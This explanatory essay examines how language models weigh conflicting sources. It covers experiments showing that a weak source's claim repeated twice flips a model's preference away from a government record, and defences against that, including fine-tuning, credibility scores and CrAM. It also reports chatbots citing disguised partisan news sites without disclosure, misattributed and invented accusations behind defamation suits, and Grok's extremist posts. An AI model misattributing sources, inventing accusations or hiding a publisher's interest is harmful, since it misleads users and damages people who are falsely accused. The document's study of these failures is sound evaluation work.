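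Each model had to choose between the two facts, first without source names and then with them. The preference score is the change in the probability of an answer:

preference score = probability with sources named − probability without them

Suppose a model gives the 1986 birth date a probability of 52% when neither table has a source. The researchers then label the 1986 table as a civil registry's and the 1987 table as a social media user's, and the probability rises to 64%. The score is the change, 12 percentage points in favour of the registry. If the model had given 90% both times because it tends to choose whichever table comes first, the score would be zero. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders to cancel out this tendency.

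The score can be positive even when the model's answer doesn't change. A rise from 30% to 42% also scores 12 points, but the model still chooses the other date. This may partly explain why Chiang and Lee, who counted changed answers, found so little effect. They also used different models and compared two kinds of website instead of, say, a government agency and an individual.

All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one labelled as having no source. In the models' combined ranking, government came first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both government and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. The order was much the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

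Models also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media users with more followers. When Schuster and colleagues presented the circulation figure as an article's ID number, the effect disappeared, so the models weren't just responding to a large number. A named individual's age, gender and academic title had only weak effects.

The researchers then added the option "Can't be answered", which is a sensible choice when two tables conflict and neither has a source. Nine of the 13 models gave it an average probability of 20% or less. The other four, all with at least 14 billion parameters, gave it between 30% and 59%. Naming the sources didn't consistently raise or lower these figures.

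Asking a model which sources it considers credible doesn't reliably predict which ones it will side with. The researchers made 195 comparisons between models' stated preferences and their choices between tables. In 38 of them, the model significantly favoured one source when asked and the other when choosing.

### How repetition reversed the order

The ranking no longer held when a weak source's claim appeared twice. The researchers paired one table from a government agency with a conflicting claim from social media, and presented the social media claim in three ways.

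| Social media side of the conflict | Average change in preference score |
|---|---|
| Two users, each with a separate copy of the table | 33.9 points |
| One user, with the same table shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 points |

All 13 models switched to favouring the social media claim in the first two cases but continued to favour the government in the third. They therefore responded mainly to the number of copies rather than the number of people making the claim. The tables didn't show whether the two users had reached their claim independently, so it isn't clear how much weight the models should have given a second user, but they should have given none to one person's repetition.

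Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not let repetition influence them. This weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original order.

Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow task, worked better. The researchers used two copies of a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. One copy, the teacher, stayed fixed. They trained the other, the student, to give the same probabilities when it saw a repeated table as the teacher gave without the repetition. To stop the student from losing its other preferences, they also trained it to match the teacher on ordinary pairs:

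training error = 0.2 × mismatch on ordinary pairs + 0.8 × mismatch on repeated pairs

The sources in training were newspapers and named individuals, while those in the test were government agencies and social media users. When a claim from a government source conflicted with a claim that had no source, fine-tuning combined with an instruction to consider credibility cut the effect of repetition by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model's preference for the government source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, so it kept 72.5% of its original preference.

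When a government source conflicted with a social media source, the treatment reduced the repetition effect by 78.3% and raised the model's preference for the government source from 3.4 points to 9.1.

Another risk is that a model trained to ignore repetition will ignore genuine corroboration. After fine-tuning, the model treated two users with separate tables more like two users named above one table. That's right if one user copied the other, but wrong if one is an independent witness, such as the river-town plant's former shift supervisor.

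### A copied dossier and a disputed official record

These experiments suggest that the river-town dossier and its two reposts could together outweigh a single reply from the permit office. Schuster and colleagues repeated tables word for word, so looser retellings could have a weaker or stronger effect.

A search tool could probably reduce the problem by merging the copies into one passage and listing the sites that published it, as in the third row of the table. The researchers say that removing duplicates would have worked in their simple setting, but that real systems can't do it so easily and shouldn't do it without considering the source. For example, if one blogger had visited the permit office and confirmed the 24 breaches, the tool would need to keep that part of the post.

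It's harder to predict which source a model will side with when a dossier contradicts a government, because Schuster and colleagues didn't test advocacy groups. A large charity might rank close to a newspaper, and the woman in the river town might rank with other individuals. Presentation may matter too. Invented newspapers did well on their names alone, so a campaign site called the *Herald* might outrank the same site under its author's name.

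Favouring official sources is often sensible. In the Boston case, it would have led a model to the right suspects. But it would have misled a model about the video of the MH17 launcher, because Russia's defence ministry gave a false location for it. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking of sources is right in every context. They note that special interests can capture institutions, and that accounts from people with little power are sometimes more credible than the official one.

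In the river-town case, the activist and the government may appear to conflict because a source is mislabeled. If the search tool labels the dossier's copy of the permit records with the activist's name, the model may give an official record only as much weight as an individual's claim. Fetching the permit office's own copy would solve this, and would be safer than trusting the dossier's attribution, because anyone can attribute a table to the permit office.

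### Documents, users and what the model already knows

Models often have their own knowledge to weigh against documents, as well as users' claims. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on common-sense and school maths questions. They added statements supporting a right or wrong answer and attributed them to a document, the user or both.

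The researchers estimated how much a correct statement from each source raised a model's odds of answering correctly. With GPT-4o mini on the common-sense questions, a correct statement from a user multiplied the odds by about 12, and one from a document by about 18. Documents had more influence than users in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, strengthened this tendency. Before post-training, the Llama models gave users slightly more weight than documents.

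Li and colleagues classified most of the models as "impressionable", meaning they accepted good and bad information alike. When a model's own answer was wrong, it adopted a correct statement 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the source and question set. When its own answer was right and the statement was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Further training on varied examples made the models better at telling helpful statements from harmful ones.

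The models could often answer these questions unaided. A model probably has no information about an obscure chemical plant, so it has even less basis for rejecting a false claim about the plant in a dossier. GPT-4o and the Llama 3 models are also old, and more capable models may reject false claims more often. In this study, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini relied on their own knowledge much more than the Llama models did.

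### Preferred sites in live searches

Newer models still have strong source preferences when they search the web themselves. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, October 2026) reports on 12 models working as agents, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The agents searched for products, hotels and academic papers, then chose which results to show the user.

A website may do well because its results are better. To rule this out, the researchers compared items that met the same requirements, and had a separate model judge them without seeing the source. They also rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favoured some sites and avoided others in each kind of search, and they largely agreed on which. For example, most favoured Booking.com and many avoided Expedia.

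They then compared pairs of items in which one met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where an agent chose exactly one of the two. The agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a disfavoured site, 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

The site's name partly caused these preferences. When Song and colleagues swapped the labels and left the items unchanged, every model chose an item more often if it carried a preferred site's name. In searches for academic papers, which most resemble a choice between documents, the difference was 9 to 21 percentage points. Hiding the names weakened the preferences.

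The researchers also showed how training can create such a preference. They invented pairs of shops and trained three models to choose the better of two products. When one shop had the better product in 80% of the training examples, the models later chose that shop 70% to 75% of the time, even when the products were equally good. When each shop had the better product half the time, the models showed almost no preference.

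A model could similarly learn to ignore campaign sites altogether if the people who rate its answers usually prefer those based on newspapers, often for good reasons. It would then miss the occasional campaign page with the best records. Shopping is very different from investigating a chemical plant, though, so this is only a plausible risk.

Agents also relied on a site's name when information was missing. If a shopper wanted a low price and the listing didn't give one, an agent might choose a preferred shop because it was usually cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both listings reduced the preferred shop's share of choices by 3 to 28 points in all five models tested. Telling the agents that the shop had nothing to do with the price made almost no difference. For a disputed accusation, this suggests that giving the model the permit records may work better than telling it to ignore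 who published them.

### Giving the system credibility scores

Developers can supply their own judgement of each source instead of leaving source preferences to the model. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested several ways to do this on CONFACT, a dataset of 611 fact-checked claims for which a web search returned both supporting and opposing pages. They took their publisher ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check.

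Of the 611 claims, 486 were false, so a system that always answered "no" would be right 80% of the time. The researchers also used an F1 score, which gives true and false claims equal importance. On that measure, methods that used the ratings in different ways had quite different results:

| How the system used the ratings | F1, Llama 3.1 | F1, Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 66.1 | 70.8 |
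| Removed pages from low-rated publishers | 66.3 | 71.0 |
| Moved highly rated pages up the ranking | 62.8 | 67.8 |
| Gave the model a description of each publisher | 68.0 | 73.1 |

Giving the model a description worked best, but the gain was only about 2 points. Ge and colleagues report a 10-point gain for Llama on these claims, but their detailed results show a gain of at most about 3 points when the rest of the prompting method stays the same.

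Reranking did worse than ignoring the ratings, probably because a reputable page isn't always relevant. In a search about the river-town plant, reranking might move a respected newspaper's general article on water pollution above the only page with the permit readings. Removing low-rated pages can also take away evidence the model needs to recognise a false claim.

*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies credibility scores inside the language model. Components called attention heads control how much each word in the input affects the processing of the others. CrAM uses about 100 examples to identify the heads that contribute most to wrong answers, then reduces the attention those heads give to low-scoring documents, without retraining the model.

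The researchers tested the method by adding one false document, written by GPT-3.5, to four relevant Wikipedia passages. These are the percentages of trivia questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

| Documents and method | Ideal scores | Scores from GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Four good documents only | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| False document added, no scores used | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| Scores written in the prompt | 53.5% | 49.5% |
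| Low-scoring documents removed | Not tested | 57.7% |
| CrAM | 64.4% | 62.2% |

One false document in five cut accuracy by over 27 points, and CrAM recovered nearly all of the loss. But it did so using ideal credibility scores, which researchers assigned knowing which document was false. The false documents were also much simpler than a dossier, since GPT-3.5 wrote each one to support a particular wrong answer.

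CrAM's arithmetic would cause trouble with documents of mixed quality. It rescales the scores before applying them:

weight = (document's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

Suppose the permit office scores 9, a newspaper 8 and the dossier 7. Their weights become 1, 0.5 and 0, so the adjusted heads ignore the dossier even though it scored fairly well. If the search had returned the dossier with two blogs that scored 3, the dossier's weight would have been 1. In either case, the dossier's true count of breaches gets the same weight as its unsupported claim of poisoning.

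### Who sets the scores

Most campaigners have no published rating. Ge and colleagues tried to fill such gaps with descriptions that a language model wrote from web searches. With these included, removing low-rated pages reduced Llama's F1 score to 62.3, below the 66.1 it achieved without ratings. Web searches would turn up little about the woman in the river town, and a system might treat her as unreliable just because she is unknown.

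Models can also estimate credibility from the documents themselves, but the benefit may be small. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its documents were before revising its answers, and its score on a test of common misconceptions rose from 85.03 to 85.19. *ReliableRAG* (2026) reports that CAG, an earlier model trained to use credibility scores, correctly answered 5.8% of one set of multi-step questions with ideal scores and 4.7% with scores from an automatic evaluator.

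Developers can set the scores by hand instead, as in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). That method did worse than ordinary search on some questions, and the paper warns that an attacker might give misleading content a trusted source's label. A developer may also have a conflict of interest, as OpenAI would if it rated the publishers of *The OpenAI Files*.

If developers use scores, they should let outsiders see and challenge them, as Wikipedia's editors do with their source list. Where they can, they should also score each passage instead of giving the whole document one number.

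## Chatbots and disguised campaign sites in the 2026 US midterms

In most experiments on conflicting documents, researchers tell the models who published each one, but publishers on the open web can obscure who they are. Before the November 2026 US midterms, political groups ran websites that looked like independent local newspapers, and chatbots often cited them. Journalists call these "pink slime" sites, after a cheap filler used in ground beef.

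Both progressive and conservative funders pay for such sites, according to the Tow Center's *"Pink Slime" Partisan journalism and the future of local news*. Most of the sites contain no locally reported stories. Their articles may be accurate and still leave out whatever would hurt the sponsor's candidate, which is the same selection problem that a dossier poses.

### NewsGuard's count

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked seven chatbots election questions related to six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites. Its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine on 25 September. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one partisan site, and only one of those 81 told the user that a cited site was partisan. In 7.7% of all answers, a partisan site was the only source named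 in the text itself.

The percentages for the individual chatbots fit a total of 24 answers each:

| Chatbot | Answers citing a partisan site | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 17 | 70.8% |
| Copilot | 13 | 54.2% |
| Perplexity | 13 | 54.2% |
| Claude | 12 | 50.0% |
| Gemini | 10 | 41.7% |
| Meta AI | 9 | 37.5% |
| Grok | 7 | 29.2% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between ChatGPT and Grok, but Claude and Gemini are only two answers apart.

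SEJ's *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms* (2026) reproduces the opening of the Politico article, in which the analysts explain that "nearly half" applies to questions about candidates and issues the partisan sites had covered, not to election questions in general. Testing those questions is a sensible way to find out what chatbots do when such a page is available, but it doesn't show how often voters come across one.

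*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a much larger study of 151,872 answers about 63 close races. The study used questions that people really ask, taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions. Gardner's organisation, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the research. In answers to an added set of questions about attacks on Democratic candidates, 8.3% of citations were to partisan outlets.

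That is far lower than NewsGuard's 48.2%, but the two figures count different things. Answers in the larger study averaged about ten citations each. If that also holds for the questions about attacks, 8.3% is nearly one partisan citation per answer. The category also isn't limited to sites that disguise themselves, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts NewsGuard's figure.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of NewsGuard's answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. Publishing frequency probably matters more than how many sites each side owns, since the Tow Center found that the vast majority of pink slime sites belonged to Metric Media, a network with ties to conservative and pro-business groups. The two percentages add up to 48.2%, which means that no answer cited sites from both sides.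 Readers therefore never got an answer in which each side's sites supplied what the other's had left out.

### Where the publisher's interest drops out

The website of *The Alaska Independent* was registered on 30 May 2026, five months before a close Senate election in the state. In August the *Juneau Independent*, a local news outlet, reported that a group called American Independent Media was behind the site. As Novaknown notes, the *Juneau Independent* also said it had no connection with the similarly named site. The Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind another new site, *The Alaska Navigator*.

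Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about the Senate race, and the search tool returns an article from *The Alaska Independent*. The chatbot summarises the article and names the publication. The attribution is accurate, and a checker who looked only for a citation would pass the answer. But the voter still doesn't know that a political group chose the story, because the group published it under a newspaper-style name and the chatbot didn't mention the group's interest.

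The citation could even make the claim more persuasive, because the name suggests a local reporter with no stake in the race. The name might also influence the model, since models in controlled experiments favoured newspapers over individuals even when researchers had invented both.

From August onward, a second search, for the publisher's name, could have turned up the *Juneau Independent*'s report. The chatbot would only have needed to treat the publisher's identity as part of the question, without investigating the ownership itself.

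Campaigns also try to influence chatbots openly. NOTUS, a Washington news site, describes efforts in both parties. Two former analytics chiefs of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, for example, built a tool that tracks chatbots' answers about candidates and the sources used. Readers know that a candidate's own website promotes the candidate, so a chatbot that names the site as its source gives them most of what they need to judge the answer. Such sites made up only 4.6% of citations in Gardner's study.

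Good sourcing and accuracy don't always go together. Gardner reports that Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three questions about how to vote, and ChatGPT to one in ten. In NewsGuard's audit, which used different questions, ChatGPT cited disguised sites more often than Claude did.

### Chatbots did better with foreign propaganda

An earlier experiment by NewsGuard and the American public broadcaster NPR, described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), was more encouraging. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. The researchers wrote two questions about each story, a neutral one asking whether the event had happened and a leading one that assumed it had. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

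NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the story at the start, accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing in the body, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time on average. For example, when the researchers asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled, all six chatbots rejected the premise.

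NPR compared chatbots with search engines by counting only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it never challenged the false story, and a page of search results failed if every relevant link repeated the story uncritically. Both standards are lenient, since a page of results could pass with one sound link and a chatbot's answer could pass with a late caveat. By these standards, the chatbots failed less often than the search engines.

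The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the ordinary links. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, Bing's failed to debunk most, and DuckDuckGo's were in between. Bing produced a summary for fewer than half of the 30 questions, so its poor result is based on fewer than 15 answers.

Some answers also got the attribution wrong. When the researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*. The magazine had never reported it, but pro-Russian sites and Russian state media had spread a video that imitated its branding. Meta AI added that it couldn't find official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph, after many readers would have stopped.

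NPR also cites research at Washington University in St. Louis in which about one in nine factual claims in Google's summaries had no support in the cited sources. A few of those claims were made up, and the rest had no citation. Google replied that its summaries sometimes combine several pages. Even if that explains many of the gaps, readers need to be able to trace an accusation to a page to find out who made it.

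### Why one-sided truths may be harder to handle

The July and September results aren't directly comparable. NPR scored whether answers were right, while NewsGuard's September figures cover what the answers cited and whether they disclosed it, so an accurate answer could pass NPR's test and fail NewsGuard's. There are still good reasons to expect chatbots to handle known falsehoods better than true but one-sided claims.

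NewsGuard had already investigated every story in the July test, and a chatbot with web access can often find a published refutation. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR about a conspiracy theory that only a Turkish source had debunked, and said the AI tool found that source. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, has found that AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Fact-checkers have much less reason to write about an accurate article that leaves something out.

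A misleading omission is harder for a model to correct than a falsehood, because there is no false statement to deny. Suppose a disguised site accurately reports that a senator voted against a bill to fund ferries, but leaves out that she voted for a larger ferry bill a week later. If a voter asks whether she opposed the ferry bill, the correct answer is yes. To give a fair picture, the model has to look for the later vote, which neither the article nor the question mentions.

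A source's reputation probably also affects whether chatbots warn users about it. In NPR's tests, ChatGPT wrote that the number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed "to originate from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts". So it can trace a claim to an interested source and tell the user, which the chatbots almost never did in September. But Chinese state media has been written about extensively, unlike *The Alaska Independent*, which hardly anyone had covered.

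Disguise has worked for foreign propagandists too. In July 2024, ten leading AI models repeated stories linked to a Russian operation 31.75% of the time, according to a Lawfare account of NewsGuard's audits. The models failed to recognise that sites with names such as the "Boston Times" were Russian propaganda. The important difference may therefore be whether a publisher is familiar rather than whether it is foreign.

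### NewsGuard's labels and its commercial interest

One remedy is to show the reader a rating. On 12 May 2026, NewsGuard (2026) announced that its browser extension would display a trust score beside each source that ChatGPT or Gemini cites. TASS, the Russian state news agency, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to "proceed with maximum caution". The extension costs $4.95 a month, and people who use the chatbots without it don't see the scores.

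A NewsGuard score would help a voter who doesn't know a site, but NewsGuard may not have rated publications that appear a few months before an election. The label also doesn't improve the answer, because the chatbot has already chosen its sources and written the text. Since each site gets one score, the label can't distinguish a dossier's records from its accusations.

NewsGuard therefore has a financial interest in showing that chatbots use bad sources. It also offers its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which uses only sites that NewsGuard rates as generally reliable. NewsGuard promises that sites posing as local news won't affect the chatbot's answers, as its analysts found they did with seven other companies' products.

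By the definition in the first section, the September audit is itself investigative advocacy, because NewsGuard benefits from its conclusion. It wasn't self-published, since Politico's editors could have refused it. NewsGuard's interest is a reason to look closely at how the analysts chose the questions and described the result, but not to doubt their simple count of 81 answers that cited the sites. The analysts open by writing that AI is "quietly shaping the perceptions of voters", but they measured citations, not voters' beliefs. A February Pew survey, cited by Novaknown, found that 13% of US adults get news from chatbots.

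Word choice also matters in the foreign propaganda tests. In its May announcement, NewsGuard called it "alarming" that leading chatbots repeated false claims 28.79% of the time. NPR wrote in a headline that chatbots did "surprisingly well", although about a quarter of their answers fell short. The measures differ a little, but the descriptions differ mainly because NPR compared the chatbots with search engines.

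NPR's July test is only partly independent support for NewsGuard's work, because NewsGuard supplied the stories and fact-checks and helped write the questions. But NPR analysed the answers itself, and Wack found a similar range of failure rates in separate audits.

### How the companies replied

The companies' replies to NPR were about the July test. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. Few people do ask leading questions based on Russian propaganda. But questions about an accusation against one chemical plant are also rare, and a wrong answer could seriously harm the people accused.

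Microsoft said it encourages users to check sources, but this is less helpful when a source's name is misleading. Anthropic said it designed Claude to note when sources "carry a particular viewpoint". NewsGuard's later results suggest that Claude often doesn't. Claude cited partisan sites in 12 answers, and only one answer across all seven chatbots identified such a site as partisan.

Microsoft's search engine no longer produces summaries for the questions NPR sent the company as failures, and Google said that some of its answers had changed. These repairs help anyone who asks the same questions, but they are weak evidence that the products now handle similar questions better.

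### What an audit of dossiers would need to test

Unlike disguised sites, many activist dossiers name their sponsors. The woman in the river town says that she is suing the plant, and the publishers of *The OpenAI Files* put their names on the website. A chatbot can report those interests without further research if its search tool returns the part of the page that mentions them. Chatbots might therefore disclose a campaigner's interest much more often than one time in 81. They might also cite dossiers less often than disguised sites, because a campaign group's name doesn't sound like a newspaper's.

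The shortage of other sources is more likely to also affect investigative advocacy. A small-town plant may have even less coverage than a Senate candidate, so a chatbot could draw most of an answer from a single dossier.

To find out, researchers could question chatbots about dossiers whose claims have been settled, like those proposed earlier for testing training data. The set should include some accusations that proved right, because otherwise a chatbot could get full marks by distrusting every campaigner. The researchers would need neutral questions, leading questions and general ones that don't mention the accusation, such as "What is this company known for?" Gardner found that chatbots cited different sources when asked about attacks on candidates, so using only one style of question could give a misleading result.

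Each answer would need several separate marks. In the river-town case, these would cover whether it reports the 24 breaches correctly, presents the concealment as the author's inference, mentions her lawsuit when a claim depends on her word, and finds the company's reply or the letter to the council. The researchers should also record how far down the answer any caveat appears, and run the same questions through an ordinary search engine.

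Testers would learn more if they could save the extracts that the search tool gave the model. If the lawsuit isn't in the extract, the developer needs to fix retrieval, perhaps by always including a page's statement about its author. If the lawsuit is in the extract but the chatbot leaves it out, the problem is in how the model writes. Outsiders often can't see these extracts, but they could build two versions of a test site, one with the disclosure next to the accusation and one with it on a separate page. They should also keep some questions unpublished, so that they can repeat the test after the companies have corrected the answers to the published ones.

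## What a model should say: developers' rules and defamation law

Testers have to decide what a good answer about a dossier would be before they can grade a chatbot's answer. Developers have published rules on how their models should treat contested claims, and defamation law limits what anyone can safely repeat about a person or company. Neither was written with activist dossiers in mind, so both leave gaps.

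### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the 2025 version includes the rule "Assume an objective point of view". This is a user-level rule, so a user can override it, for example by asking for a one-sided essay. Under this rule, OpenAI told its models to describe significant viewpoints fairly, and defined significance by "representation in high-quality sources".

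That works for a controversy that newspapers and scientists have covered, but it helps less with the river-town plant, about which high-quality sources may have published nothing. A model that applied the rule strictly might ignore the dossier altogether, including its lead to the permit office. OpenAI also told its models to treat web pages and uploaded files as untrusted. That rule is meant to keep models from following instructions hidden in those sources, and it doesn't cover how far to believe their factual claims.

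Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to addressing the problem. Anthropic asks Claude to show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites" and to express no more and no less confidence than the evidence supports, even when that means disagreeing with an official body. The second principle would let Claude accept the permit records and doubt the poisoning claim. But the first is about websites rather than claims, and Anthropic gives no guidance on a genuine record that appears on an unreliable site, so Claude has to judge that for itself. The midterm audit suggests that general principles don't reliably make chatbots disclose a publisher's interest.

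xAI has published many of the prompts that it gives Grok. In July 2025 it told Grok to look for sources representing all parties when a question involved current events or subjective claims. The next instruction was "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and xAI added that Grok needn't repeat this to the user. Another new line told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated.

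Within days Grok was posting antisemitic messages on X and praising Hitler. xAI deleted the line about political incorrectness and apologised. It blamed a separate update that had made Grok echo users' extremist posts, so the timing doesn't show that the media instruction caused Grok's messages. xAI kept a version of that instruction in the prompt for Grok 4. Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering, so xAI told it to rely on its own analysis rather than on the stated beliefs of Musk or the company.

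The media instruction covers viewpoints, not facts, so it is narrower than its critics sometimes suggested. Its weakness is that it singles out the media, though campaigners, companies and people posting on X have viewpoints too, and xAI gave no matching warning about them. Keeping the assumption from users makes this worse, because they can't tell that Grok has discounted a newspaper's judgement or decide whether it was right to.

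### Repeating an accusation under US law

A defamatory statement is a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. Under the republication rule in the United States, a person who repeats one is generally as liable as the person who first made it. Adding "according to a local activist" is good practice, but it isn't a defence on its own.

The injured person usually has to prove fault as well. Public figures must show actual malice, meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. In most states, a private person only has to show carelessness. The managers of a small-town chemical plant are probably private people, so a false accusation against them carries more legal risk than one against Sam Altman.

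Two privileges protect some accurate reports of accusations that turn out to be false. The fair report privilege covers fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings and, in many states, official records. A model that reports the 24 breaches from the permit office's files would have a good claim to it, even if the office had made a mistake. Some courts require the publisher to make clear that the information comes from an official record, which is another reason to cite the permit office instead of the dossier. The privilege can also cover the woman's lawsuit, though states differ on whether it applies before a judge has acted on a complaint. It doesn't cover her dossier, which isn't an official document.

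The neutral reportage privilege might cover a dossier, but courts disagree about whether it exists. It comes from *Edwards v. National Audubon Society* (1977). The Audubon Society, an advocacy group for bird conservation, had accused scientists who defended the pesticide DDT of being paid to lie, and *The New York Times* reported the accusation and named the scientists. A federal appeals court in New York ruled for the newspaper, holding that the press may accurately and neutrally report serious charges that a responsible, prominent organisation makes against public figures, whether or not the reporter privately believes the charges.

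Pennsylvania's highest court rejected the privilege in 2004, and the US Supreme Court has never adopted it. Even in a court that accepts it, the privilege would be hard to claim here, because the woman in the river town isn't a prominent organisation and the managers aren't public figures. A report on a large charity's accusation against a famous executive would have a better chance.

Section 230, a 1996 law, generally prevents courts from treating a website or search engine as the publisher of what somebody else wrote. In *Can AI Libel You?*, Volokh and Bambauer discuss why it doesn't protect AI companies when their systems invent false claims. A post republished by Spill makes the same distinction between Google's search results and its AI answers. A chatbot that quotes the dossier word for word falls between these cases, because the accusation is the woman's but the developer's system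 chose the quotation and wrote the sentences around it.

### Where the errors came from in recent lawsuits

Recent lawsuits are mostly about a different mistake, in which an AI system attached an accusation to the wrong person or made one up. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, sued Google over AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The company says the summaries falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes the complaint, in which Wolf River says Google cited numerous sources and none contained the claim. One customer allegedly cancelled a $150,000 contract after reading the claim.

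The attorney general had sued several other solar companies, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Google Removes Defamation Action Targeting AI Overview* (2025), so the most likely explanation is that Google's system drew on a true report but named the wrong defendant. No court has tested that explanation. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the defamation case back to state court because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, without deciding the merits.

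Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, has sued Meta and Google over statements their AI models made about him. He settled with Meta in August 2025, four months after suing it, and agreed to advise the company on AI bias. They settled before any court had established why Meta's chatbot made false statements about him. His later suit against Google seems to involve a different model and mostly different falsehoods, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI* (2025).

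Starbuck's complaint against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. He says that Google's tools fabricated the sources too. Google doesn't contend that the statements were true. It asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case, arguing that Starbuck hadn't shown who read the statements, and hadn't shown actual malice by anyone at Google or any damage to himself. None of its arguments relied on Section 230. On 24 July 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case, which can proceed to the exchange of evidence.

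We can learn little from that decision about where the errors came from, because at this stage the judge had to accept Starbuck's account and decide only whether he could possibly win. Adams (2026) recounts in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* that Google's AI told Starbuck it had shown falsehoods about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias". The judge accepted both statements as possibly true, but they would be poor evidence at trial. A chatbot normally has no access to its usage figures or its makers' intentions, and one that invents criminal records could easily have invented these statements too.

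The dates of Starbuck's letters are more useful evidence. He says that Google's legal department received them on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods and the responsible staff ignored them, that would help prove actual malice. Google also cited its warnings that AI answers may be wrong, and a Georgia case that OpenAI had won partly because of similar warnings. Adams replied that the Georgia court had seen evidence of what the warnings said and who saw them before ruling.

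Another suit against Google, also unproven, alleges that the attribution itself was false. James Keene, whose work as an FBI informant inspired the television series *Black Bird*, alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence "according to Wikipedia". He says that the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. The description fits a convict whom Keene befriended in prison for the FBI, so the system may have combined information about the two men. Keene amended his complaint in October 2026 to add newer statements, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), a report from a small website.

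A German court has already ruled against Google. When people searched for either of two Munich publishers and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam", an AI Overview linked the publisher to scams, according to a commentary from UTS (2026), an Australian university. The system had apparently confused the publishers with other companies. Google argued that users could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and treated the summary as Google's own statement, Spill reports. It ordered Google to stop making the claims and pay 80% of the legal costs, Connor wrote for the broadcaster DW. The ruling is preliminary, and Google said it would appeal. Starbuck, by contrast, will have to prove what people at Google knew in order to win.

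None of these cases decides what happens when a chatbot accurately repeats an activist's accusation. They do suggest that before a model cites a page for an accusation, it should check that the page is about the right person or company and that it contains the accusation.

### Three answers about the river-town plant

Suppose a user asks, "Did the plant poison the town?" A model that repeats the dossier might write:

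> Yes. The plant poisoned the town by dumping toxic chemicals in the river 24 times, and its managers hid it from residents.

"Yes" and "poisoned" assert a harm that nobody has measured. "Dumping" suggests that the plant did it on purpose, and "hid" turns the author's inference about the managers into a fact. The number 24 is correct, which makes the rest more convincing than it should be. Putting "according to a local activist" at the front would show whose account this is, but the user still couldn't tell that only one of the claims is backed by a public record.

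A more cautious model might dismiss the dossier:

> There is no credible evidence for this. The accusation comes from an activist who is suing the plant, and no independent source has confirmed it.

Many users would take "this" to mean that the plant hadn't polluted the river, although the permit office has confirmed 24 breaches. "No credible evidence" also sounds like the result of a thorough investigation, though the model may have read only three web pages. The mention of the lawsuit is accurate but discredits the permit records along with her accusations.

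This answer is nonetheless the safest for the developer. The plant has nothing to sue over, and the residents can't sue for defamation over a true finding that a chatbot left out. A developer that worried only about lawsuits would gradually train its models to answer like this.

A better answer separates what the records establish from what the author infers and from what nobody knows:

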